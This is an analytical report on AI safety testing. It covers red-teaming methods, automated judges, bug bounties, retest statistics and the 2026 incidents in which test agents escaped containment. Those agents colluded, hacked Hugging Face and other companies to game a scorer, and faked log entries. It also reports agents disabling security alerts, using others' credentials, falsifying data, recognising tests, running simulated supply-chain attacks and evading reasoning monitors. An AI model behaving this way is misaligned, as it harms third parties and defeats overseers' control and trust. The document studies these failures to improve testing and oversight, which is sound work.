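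One of Anthropic's main complaints is about tests that consist of a single question. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes Anthropic's example of a user who gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a widowed relative. Each question might look harmless alone. Anthropic therefore has one model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers, and it fails the whole conversation if any answer is inappropriate. This standard is much stricter than grading each answer separately. If each of five answers independently had a 2% chance of being inappropriate, about 9.6% of conversations would fail.

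Anthropic also wants companies to measure unnecessary refusals. A refund agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless to the shop. Similarly, a model that refuses to discuss suicide at all can score well on a test that counts refusals while failing someone who needs help.

The tests can themselves be dangerous. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that, after incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped many of the tests that gave models internet access.

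### What insiders have that a visiting auditor usually lacks

Internal red teams can attack a model while the company is still training it, so they can find a fault before anyone depends on the model. They can also compare partly trained versions to work out where the fault came from. AIUC's testers, by contrast, attack a vendor's finished agent, and usually nobody at the vendor can retrain the underlying model.

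Internal teams can also look at what happens in live use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that was told by a user not to send Slack messages, thought this included monitoring notifications, and so disabled security alerts. An outside tester would probably not have thought of that scenario. OpenAI can take real conversations, remove identifying details and have several models continue from the same point. This gives a fairer comparison than live use, where each model gets different tasks.

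Insiders can also search the training data for an attack that the model resisted, as a notified body can under the EU AI Act.

Internal teams' biggest advantage may be time, because an outside tester with four business days could do little of the testing that OpenAI does internally. OpenAI gives what it calls auditor agents considerable computing power to explore how a model might misbehave. The agents change the task and its surroundings, watch the response, and adapt. They have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI checks findings that expose a gap in its fixed tests and turns them into new tests.

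Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company hopes to close the gap between what it understands about its systems and what its evaluators understand. Deep access can narrow that gap, but it doesn't give evaluators the authority to repair the model.

### Defences tuned to the company's own attacker

A model trained against one attacker may learn to recognise that attacker's methods rather than a general defence. In the Gemini tests, attacks with random-looking text almost disappeared, while plain-language attacks remained a serious problem. A stronger automated attacker may not solve this, because an attacker and a defender built by the same company from similar models could easily have the same blind spots.

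One remedy is to keep part of the test out of training. Google DeepMind left out the calendar tool, and the result is good evidence for this approach, because testing the email tool alone would have put the strongest attack at 53.6% instead of 94.6%. Anthropic recommends new and varied test questions, since a model can score well by recognising questions from its training data. Keeping a test set unseen takes some discipline, because the set becomes a little less useful each time engineers look at the failures and adjust the model.

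Companies can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. A developer has had less opportunity to tune its model to a rival's tests, and the rival has little reason to be lenient. However, the exercise covered only released models, so users were already exposed to any faults it found.

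### Automated judges that make mistakes

Kumari lists several errors that Anthropic has found in language models used as judges. These judges can miss harmful information, or give higher scores to longer answers or to models from their own company. They might also pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning.

Even a fairly accurate judge can distort the results when successful attacks are rare. Suppose the red team makes 1,000 attempts to get abusive messages out of the refund agent and 20 succeed. The judge catches 80% of the successes and wrongly flags 1% of the failures, so it reports about 26 successes, about 10 of which are false alarms. If engineers then cut the true number to five, the judge would report about 14. A repair that prevented three-quarters of the successful attacks would appear to have prevented less than half.

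If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can correct for them. The true success rate is (q − f)/(s − f), where q is the reported success rate, s is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly flags as successes. For the first round above, this gives (0.0258 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01), or 2%.

To estimate s and f, people have to grade a sample of conversations themselves, including some that the judge marked safe, because any successful attacks it missed are among those. Ryan reports that Anthropic recommends checking AI judges against human experts and publishing the statistical uncertainty. A result from TASTE, a benchmark Anthropic introduced in August 2026, suggests why this is necessary. The tested model agreed with experienced human researchers only 60% of the time when assessing proposals for AI safety research. Since that is a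 different task, the figure isn't an estimate of how often judges misread jailbreaks.

It is safer, where possible, to use tests that a program can score without people or a language model judging the results. Google DeepMind's program only had to check whether Gemini had used the right tool with the right private detail. A shop could check its agent's payments the same way, but it would still need people or a language model to judge whether the agent had been rude.

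### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic has seen this happen and thinks models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model might recognise those too.

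Anthropic now bases some scenarios on records of real internal work and makes the surrounding computer systems more realistic. OpenAI compared test results with live use for models that often reason about what a test measures, and found that they respected warnings more often in live use than in comparable tests. This surprised the company, since one would expect a model to behave better when it reasons that it is being tested. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in live use, so the scores seem more reliable for ranking models than for predicting how often one will misbehave.

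### Schedule pressure

If a red team finds a serious fault a week before a release, managers who want to meet the date have a reason to call the fault minor. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches and resigned in the autumn of 2026. Robinson said that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that rules and laws would not be enough without a change of culture. His remark is evidence of a cultural problem, but it doesn't show that a deadline weakened any particular test.

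An obvious remedy is to have the red team report to someone who isn't responsible for the release date. The board committees in the White House Accord could fill this role. Deciding in advance which results would stop a release would also help. There is little public evidence on how well either measure works at AI companies. A separate reporting line also depends on staff being willing to use it, and the three researchers OpenAI dismissed warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

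### Failures that stay private

A company can fix a fault it finds internally without disclosing it. Google DeepMind did publish its 94.6% result, which didn't give criminals much help and made the rest of its results more believable. OpenAI publishes some cases, including the disabled security alerts, under a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. Outsiders can examine the evidence and OpenAI's interpretation of it, but they can't easily tell what the company left out.

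Companies could reduce this problem by publishing the same figures for every release, such as the best success rate of an attacker that adapts to the new version, along with the number of attempts. Fixing the list in advance would make it harder to publish only flattering results. An outside reviewer who saw the complete records could confirm that nothing was missing.

### Bug bounties

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report a working attack. Because it usually pays for results rather than time, hundreds of people with different ideas can try without being hired. This suits the search for a single powerful attack, such as a universal jailbreak, which works on many different forbidden requests. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report includes a section on the availability and repair of highly effective universal jailbreaks, and a bounty can supply evidence for such a section.

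If a bounty program produces few or no reports, the system may be strong, or the reward may be too small to interest skilled attackers, who may prefer to keep or sell what they find. The company should therefore publish how many people took part and roughly how long they tried. The company also sets the bounty's scope, so a narrow bounty can miss the same attacks as a narrow red-team plan.

Comparing the two sets of findings can give a rough estimate of how many faults remain undiscovered. Suppose the internal team finds 40 faults, bounty hunters find 20, and 10 are on both lists. The bounty hunters found a quarter of the internal team's faults, so if they found a quarter of all faults, there are about 80 in total. Together the two groups have found 50, which leaves about 30. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It assumes that every fault is equally easy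 to find and that the two groups search independently. In practice both groups will tend to find the easy ones, so the number left is probably higher than 30.

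## The test incidents of 2026: what internal and outsourced testing missed

In 2026, AI models broke into the systems of real organisations during tests of how well the models could hack. OpenAI ran one of these tests itself. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for AI developers, built the environments for several others, in which models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reached the open internet by mistake.

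The incidents happened during capability tests, not certification tests. The testers had reduced or switched off the models' usual safeguards to find out what the models could do. Even so, the incidents are the best public evidence of how well testers control their own tests.

### OpenAI's test and the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet through a server that supplied them with software. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates:

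| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity. Staff trace it to the test and decide that they don't need to stop it |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that someone has taken control of the software server, and they shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
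| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents that are attacking its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI discovered the break-in nine days after it began, and Hugging Face noticed it first. The alert that led OpenAI to the break-in was about an attack on OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had not attacked those systems, OpenAI might have needed Hugging Face to trace the break-in, which Hugging Face could have done because it had found the name of OpenAI's server during its investigation.

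The more serious failure came two weeks before the break-in, when staff correctly traced the first alert to agents that were exchanging messages and probing the network, but let the test continue. Another internal team had seen similar behaviour in late May. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand the significance of the messages in early July, and that some early signals could, in hindsight, have triggered a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. The monitoring worked, at least in part, but nobody with enough authority acted on the alerts. This mistake is easy to make in a hacking test because an alert about hacking can look like a sign that the test is going well.

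### What METR and Redwood Research added

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises over three visits. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

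The investigators found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI's report, the agents thought Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Faults in the test had made many of these agents' tasks impossible. Some agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment but took part anyway.

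The investigators also found that agents had faked some entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts, although every case they found was small and experimental. This matters to anyone who relies on a tester's logs, because the model under test may be able to alter them.

The quality of the investigation depended on what OpenAI provided. The original plan was for two days on site with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much broader set, and the investigators substantially revised their report. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

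OpenAI could redact any non-public information and allowed only thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning. The investigators report that, apart from the omissions they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this concern affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their findings, but their concern is a good example of the soft pressure that METR's Saurous described to California's senators.

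The agreed scope is a bigger limitation because it excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach went, and whether OpenAI had investigated it properly. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis only of events from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. Either way, the outside investigators didn't examine why staff let the test continue after the first alert. The public account of OpenAI's performance as a tester therefore comes from OpenAI, and the investigators neither checked that account nor saw it before publication.

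### The tests that Irregular built

Irregular's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were supposed to be offline, but Irregular's environment had live internet access.

| Developer | When the model broke in | Who found out, and when | How long it went unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
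| Anthropic, one incident | January | Anthropic, in August | About seven months |
| Anthropic, three incidents | April at the earliest | Anthropic, on 24 July | About three months for the earliest |
| Google, three companies | May | Irregular told Google in late July | Two to three months |
| OpenAI, one website | Unclear | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | Unclear |
| Meta, one company | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

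Irregular was involved in all of these cases, but the developers share the blame. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic's prompt told the models they had no internet access, and neither company had checked this. Anthropic also had the transcripts and could have found the breaches months earlier.

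Anthropic's first search, of 141,006 test runs, missed the January breach. The company found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, then scanned about 481 million more transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. It will have access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to staff who are allowed to share confidential information. These terms are much better than those OpenAI offered in July.

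OpenAI (2026) describes a breach of a real website that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. Google's case began with a similar coincidence during a test that Irregular ran, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Meta's breach also occurred in an Irregular evaluation, The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports.

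Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that all the disclosures concern one underlying issue, which came from a single test scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The post gives neither dates nor a total number of breaches, so outsiders can't tell whether the list is complete.

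### Who noticed, and how long it took

Most of these discoveries seem to have resulted from Hugging Face detecting the attack on its systems. Its disclosure helped OpenAI recognise that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to start reviewing its tests two days later. Anthropic told Irregular what it had found on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI about a similar breach on 29 July and contacted Google at about the same time. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, some of the older breaches might still be unknown.

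The other victims were less likely to notice. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected by its first set of incidents, and neither had detected anything. A tester therefore can't rely on victims to report an incident.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for developers, did much better. It started a cyber test on 25 July with internet access deliberately switched on, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond what it had permitted. Its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI noticed the problem in three days, whereas Irregular, also an outside tester, took months. The comparison somewhat favours AISI because its test began after OpenAI's disclosure, when every tester had reason to be alert.

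There were few incidents, and several dates are missing, so the record doesn't show whether internal or external testers are safer. OpenAI missed warnings about its own test. For months, neither the outside firm Irregular nor the developers that hired it noticed Irregular's breaches.

Occasional checks of the logs would probably have missed the harmful runs. Anthropic's first search found six among 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have had to read about 55,000. Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

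Google was slower to inform the public. It confirmed its three breaches on 18 September, about seven weeks after Irregular told it about them, and only because The Wall Street Journal had asked. It had informed the three companies and federal authorities. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google saw no need for a public announcement because the breaches caused no harm. Google also didn't consider them misaligned behaviour, because the model stopped when it identified the targets as real. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, but companies that offer bounties invite the attacks, which these three had not done.

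### What an accreditor would have to check

An accreditation scheme for testers would need to examine at least four things: containment, written authorisation, logging and a duty to report.

Containment means that the test can't affect anyone outside it. After the incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, published in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By default, the test environment should have no internet access, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. The tester should also have the model try to break out under close human supervision, and confirm that each task is solvable. An accreditor should test containment rather than accept a network diagram as proof, for example by picking a test environment at random and trying to reach an outside website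 from it.

Written authorisation should identify the systems the tester may attack and show that their owners agreed. A fictional company has no owner to ask, so the tester has to check that its name and web address don't belong to anyone real. Irregular says it normally does this but missed a little-known domain. It also points out that somebody can register a matching domain after the test is written, so the tester needs to repeat the check before each run.

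The model's instructions should state the same limits. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems were off limits. Anthropic now wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second sentence may be false. Testers still need containment even when the limits are clear, because some of OpenAI's agents knowingly went beyond their instructions.

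An accreditor would check that the tester records everything the model does, keeps the records where the model can't change them, and monitors them during the test. Irregular argues that ordinary monitoring tools are poorly suited to this because they flag the hacking that the test requires. A monitor given the list of permitted targets could focus on traffic to anywhere else. The monitor shouldn't rely on the model's reasoning alone. When Anthropic tried new monitors that review reasoning after a run, they missed one of the worst incidents because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. An accreditor could test these safeguards by making a harmless forbidden connection and timing how long the tester takes to notice.

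A duty to report would set deadlines for telling the developer and the victims. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and notified Irregular and the affected organisations the following Monday, so a 72-hour limit, like the one Illinois sets for developers' reports to the state, looks achievable. Anthropic's published list of practices doesn't include such a duty. OpenAI said in August that it would review its terms for outside testing, including how testers notify it of incidents.

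It is unclear whether any accreditation scheme checks all four. Anthropic's practices are conditions that one developer sets for its partners, and no independent body confirms that the partners meet them. AIUC accredits auditors who don't run the attacks. ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing laboratories in general, so whether it covered all four would depend largely on how an accreditation body applied it to tests of AI systems that can attack uninvolved third parties. California may have the best opportunity to include these checks, because it is still writing its criteria for IVOs and must already consider cybersecurity lapses when deciding whether to remove one.

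### How far the incidents apply to certification tests

A certification test of the refund agent is much less likely to lead to a break-in at another company, because the testers attack the agent itself. In the 2026 incidents, testers told the model to attack something else. The refund agent would also normally keep its safeguards and have only a few tools. The incidents are therefore no basis for estimating how often tests by AIUC or a notified body might harm outsiders.

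Some of the same precautions still apply. If testers connected the refund agent to the shop's live payment system, a successful attack could pay out real money or expose a real customer's address. The testers would need dummy accounts, the shop's written permission and a log of every refund. If the agent ran on another company's servers, they might need that company's permission too.

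## What a passed test proves and how long the result holds

A clean result can support an upper limit on how often attacks succeed, but no number of failed attacks can show that an agent is impossible to break. If 5,000 attempts to get a wrongful refund out of the shop's agent all fail, the true success rate is probably below 0.06%. That limit applies only to the version the testers attacked and to attacks like the ones they tried.

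### The rule of three

If each attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. The Wilson formula for small experiments gives a slightly higher bound, about 3.8/n, because it is the upper end of a two-sided interval.

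| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 45% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

The last column is a worst case, since the true rate could be far below the bound, or zero. But even if all 5,000 test attempts fail, a persistent thief could still have almost an even chance of breaking the agent.

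Testers usually spread their attempts over many scenarios. With 50 types of scenario, 5,000 attempts leave 100 for each, so the bound for any single type is no tighter than about 3%. A few of the 50 bounds could easily be wrong, so a buyer who wanted 95% confidence that all of them hold would have to accept a bound of about 6.7% for each.

Suppose the agent always resists 49 of the 50 types but gives in 3% of the time to one kind of sob story. Its average failure rate is 0.06%, but a thief who finds that story and tells it 100 times has a 95% chance of at least one payout.

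The rule also limits what a retest can show. In the AIUC-1 example, three of 200 attempts to redirect a refund succeeded before the repair. If all 200 fail afterwards, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/200, or 1.5%, the same rate the testers measured before the repair, so the clean retest is weak evidence that the repair worked. An engineer would get better evidence by reading the code for the new card check.

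A vendor can also pass by retaking the test. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 attempts without a failure. If the vendor takes the test three times and makes repairs in between that don't lower the failure rate, the agent has a 75% chance of passing at least one round without a failure. A test report should therefore include every round.

### Assumptions behind the bound

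The rule of three treats every attempt as independent. Automated testers often write a limited number of attacks and reword each one many times, and an agent that refuses one wording tends to refuse the others. If the 5,000 attempts were 100 attacks in 50 wordings each, and all wordings of an attack succeeded or failed together, the bound would be 3% instead of 0.06%.

The loss is smaller if the outcomes are weakly correlated. A common correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wordings and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 50 wordings and a correlation of 0.1, the 5,000 attempts count as about 850, and the bound rises to roughly 0.35%.

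The judge also has to detect successful attacks. If it would detect a share s of them but flags none in n attempts, the bound becomes 3/(s × n). A judge that detects 80% raises the bound only slightly, from 0.06% to 0.075%. But this correction assumes that the judge misses successes at random. If it never detects a wrongful refund that the agent pays in several small instalments, even a million attempts with nothing flagged are no evidence about that kind of theft.

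For a passed test to show how a model will behave in use, the model must behave in the test as it would in use. Apollo Research gave GPT-6 Astra a research task in which it could falsify data labels. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, and in none of 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm that bad data could cause. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate under those instructions is 0.015%.

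Apollo nonetheless said that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. Astra had expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at a higher one, and Apollo had only three days for the work. OpenAI made a similar point six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

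Finally, a result holds only while real attacks resemble the tested ones, and they stop doing so when attackers adapt. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Even thousands of accurate, clean results from the day before would not have shown how such a system would fare against the new technique. Similarly, Google DeepMind found that old attacks rarely worked on Gemini 2.5, but in one scenario an attack program that adapted to the model usually did.

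Testers can reduce this problem by adapting their own attacks. It then makes more sense to count teams than messages, because the thousands of messages one team sends all draw on the same few ideas. This makes the sample much smaller. If ten skilled teams each spend a week on the refund agent and all of them fail, up to 26% of similar teams might still succeed. That figure is closer to what a buyer wants to know than a bound based on 5,000 prompts.

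### Vassilev's impossibility argument

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), NIST researcher Apostol Vassilev argues that no set of guardrails can be complete, even in principle. Vassilev adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true mathematical statement.

He starts with a policy that classes each prompt as acceptable or unacceptable, and the system blocks the unacceptable ones. If prompts can be any length, there are infinitely many unacceptable ones, since anyone can lengthen an unacceptable prompt by adding harmless text. He then defines a checker as a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the program can verify. Guardrails of every kind, from input filters to approval workflows, count as checkers.

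His main theorem is that for any checker there is a true statement, related to the unacceptable prompts, that the checker cannot verify whatever proof it receives. The proof follows a version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

1. Pick a large number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits".
2. Only finitely many programs are n bits or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
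3. Write a program that searches through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts the statement.
4. This search program needs only about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount of code. For large n, it is much shorter than n bits.
5. If the search program ever output a prompt, a program shorter than n bits would have produced that prompt, and the accepted statement would be false. The checker accepts only true statements, so the search never ends, and the checker can't verify the statement for any of the prompts of which it is true.

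Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, which goes further than his proof. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether a guardrail would let it through. A guardrail that refused every prompt would be useless, but no prompt could evade it, and the theorem would still be true of it. A guardrail also doesn't need proof that a prompt is harmful before refusing it. The search program in step 3 also has to pick out the unacceptable prompts, which is the hard part of building a guardrail.

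A second theorem covers real systems, which limit prompt length. Its proof has an additional gap. In one of the two cases Vassilev considers, short programs can output every unacceptable prompt, so the statement in step 1 is false for all of these prompts. The checker should therefore not accept it, and the case gives no example of a true statement that the checker can't verify.

His informal argument is more persuasive. Human language is ambiguous, and a question about how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief. It is hard to write a finite set of rules that covers the endless ways of phrasing a request. Nobody can test every phrasing either, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) allows 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of ten tokens.

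Even if every system can be jailbroken, that doesn't establish how hard a successful jailbreak is to find. The rule of three depends only on how the testers chose their prompts, not on how many prompts are possible. Vassilev notes that his proof doesn't show attackers how to construct a jailbreak, and he recommends that defenders keep searching for new adversarial prompts and update their rules to cover them. Even after a successful jailbreak, the refund tool's card check could stop a wrong payment, and the theorem can't help determine whether that check has a bug. The theorem therefore can't show that any particular agent is unsafe, though anyone who claims to have proved an agent completely safe against prompts should have to explain how.

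### How a new version can undo an old result

AISI's pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much can change between versions. After several real incidents during hacking tests, AISI wanted to know whether Astra would attack targets outside its task. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) describes how AISI asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and used other language models to simulate everything it encountered, so it could not touch a real system. AISI ran the tests without the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, to measure what the model would attempt.

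GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people use, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.5 never completed one in a smaller set of tests (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). A company that had tested its agent on GPT-5.5 and found no such attacks would have had little reason to expect Astra's result. Ten more runs on Sol might not have revealed the risk either, since at a rate of 6.3% there is about an even chance that none of them would produce an attack.

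Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model ever did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The simulation replied only with an automated message to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval. A test that suits one version may therefore need redesigning for the next.

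OpenAI's own comparisons of the same two models, by contrast, favour Astra. Gooding reports OpenAI's claim that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time in one test and Astra 0%. In a simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work, monitors raised 34 of the more serious flags for Astra over about 54,000 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra also resisted prompt injection better. The security company Gray Swan estimated an attack success rate of 8.5% for Astra across 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27% for Sol.

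These results can all be correct because the tests put the models in different situations. AISI's tests were unusually provocative, and AISI says their main limitation is that Astra may have acted differently because it noticed the simulation. The 29.2% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the released product would attack anyone. It is much better evidence that a new model can be safer than the old one in some respects and worse in others, so an average improvement is no reason to skip a test.

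### Changes to prompts, tools and attackers

A small change to the instructions can make an old result useless, even if the model stays the same. In two sets of simulations, AISI measured Astra's behaviour with and without clearer limits. Gooding reports the first set from OpenAI's system card, and Constantin the second, which used the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack.

| Instructions to Astra | Runs | Runs with the behaviour | Rate | 95% interval |
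|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, no rule about internet access | 499 | 60 | 12% | 9.5% to 15.2% |
| First set, internet access prohibited | 500 | 2 | 0.4% | 0.1% to 1.4% |
| Second set, original instructions | 50 | 26 | 52% | 38.5% to 65.2% |
| Second set, anything not listed is out of scope | 49 | 4 | 8% | 3.2% to 19.2% |

The first set counts attempted attacks and the second counts completed ones, so they aren't directly comparable. Within each set, clearer instructions made a large difference. Vendors can add such a rule in minutes, but an engineer tidying up the instructions could delete it just as quickly and raise the rate thirtyfold.

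New tools can create failures that an earlier test could not have found. Astra's attacks depended on apparent access to the internet. An agent without that access would have shown no such attacks in testing, but that result would no longer have applied once its vendor gave it a browser.

A result can also expire without any change to the system, because attackers improve. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, 12 successes out of 12 suggest a true success rate of at least 78% under those conditions.

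Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists conditions that favoured the attacker: the models had no safeguards, no security staff responded to the intrusion, and a mistake in the network's router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A well-defended company might have stopped them. But the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost only $168, so many more attackers could afford to try. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to consider any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier outdated, whether or not they had changed their own systems.

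### Retesting by the calendar or after a change

AIUC's quarterly attacks follow a calendar. The EU's rules on substantial modification, like AIUC's list of material changes, instead use a change in the system as the trigger for a new assessment. The two approaches miss different things:

| Event | Quarterly retest | Retest after each change |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model | Testers may reach the new model three months late | Testers attack the new model before release |
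| The vendor edits the agent's instructions every week | One test covers about 13 edits | The vendor needs about 52 tests a year |
| The model's supplier updates it without notice | Testers may reach the update three months late | Nobody retests unless the vendor notices |
| Outsiders discover a new attack | Testers may try it three months late | Nobody retests unless new attacks count as a trigger |

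If changes happen at random times, each one goes untested for an average of about 45 days on a quarterly schedule and about six months on a yearly one. Testing after each important change avoids this delay but, unlike a fixed schedule, relies on the vendor to recognise such changes and admit to them.

Auditors can add old results to new ones if the agent hasn't changed. If no attempt succeeds in four quarterly rounds of 100, all 400 attempts count, and the bound is 0.75%. If the vendor replaced the model just before the last round, only the last 100 attempts count, and the bound is 3%. A certificate that reported the total for the year would make it look as if the new model had been tested four times as much as it was.

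A sensible schedule would combine the two. The vendor could run a small automated test after every edit, and a full test with adaptive attackers after adding a new model, tool or permission. A test at fixed intervals would then catch whatever the vendor overlooked. To support a bound of 1%, each small test needs about 300 clean attempts, or 15,600 a year for weekly edits. A program can easily run that many, but it is unrealistic for human testers. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that can save some of this effort by continuing a test where the results are uncertain and stopping it where they are already precise.

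Testing before a release can work. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found problems, and its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. If models were tested only once a quarter, customers might have been using this one for weeks before anyone tested it.

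### Depth, a fixed target and comparability

A point-in-time test lets skilled people study one system until they understand it. In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and found two new security flaws. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because of the product's other protections. After further analysis, its experts combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and this worked about half the time. An automated program that scored each attempt separately might well have discarded both flaws as harmless.

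Testing a frozen version also makes a result easier to explain and repeat. If a product changes daily and an attack that worked on Monday fails on Thursday, testers can't easily tell whether someone repaired the fault, an unrelated edit hid it, or the model just gave a different answer. With a frozen version, they can repeat the attack and remove parts of it to find out which part mattered. The vendor can then run the same attack on the repaired version and be more confident that any difference comes from the repair.

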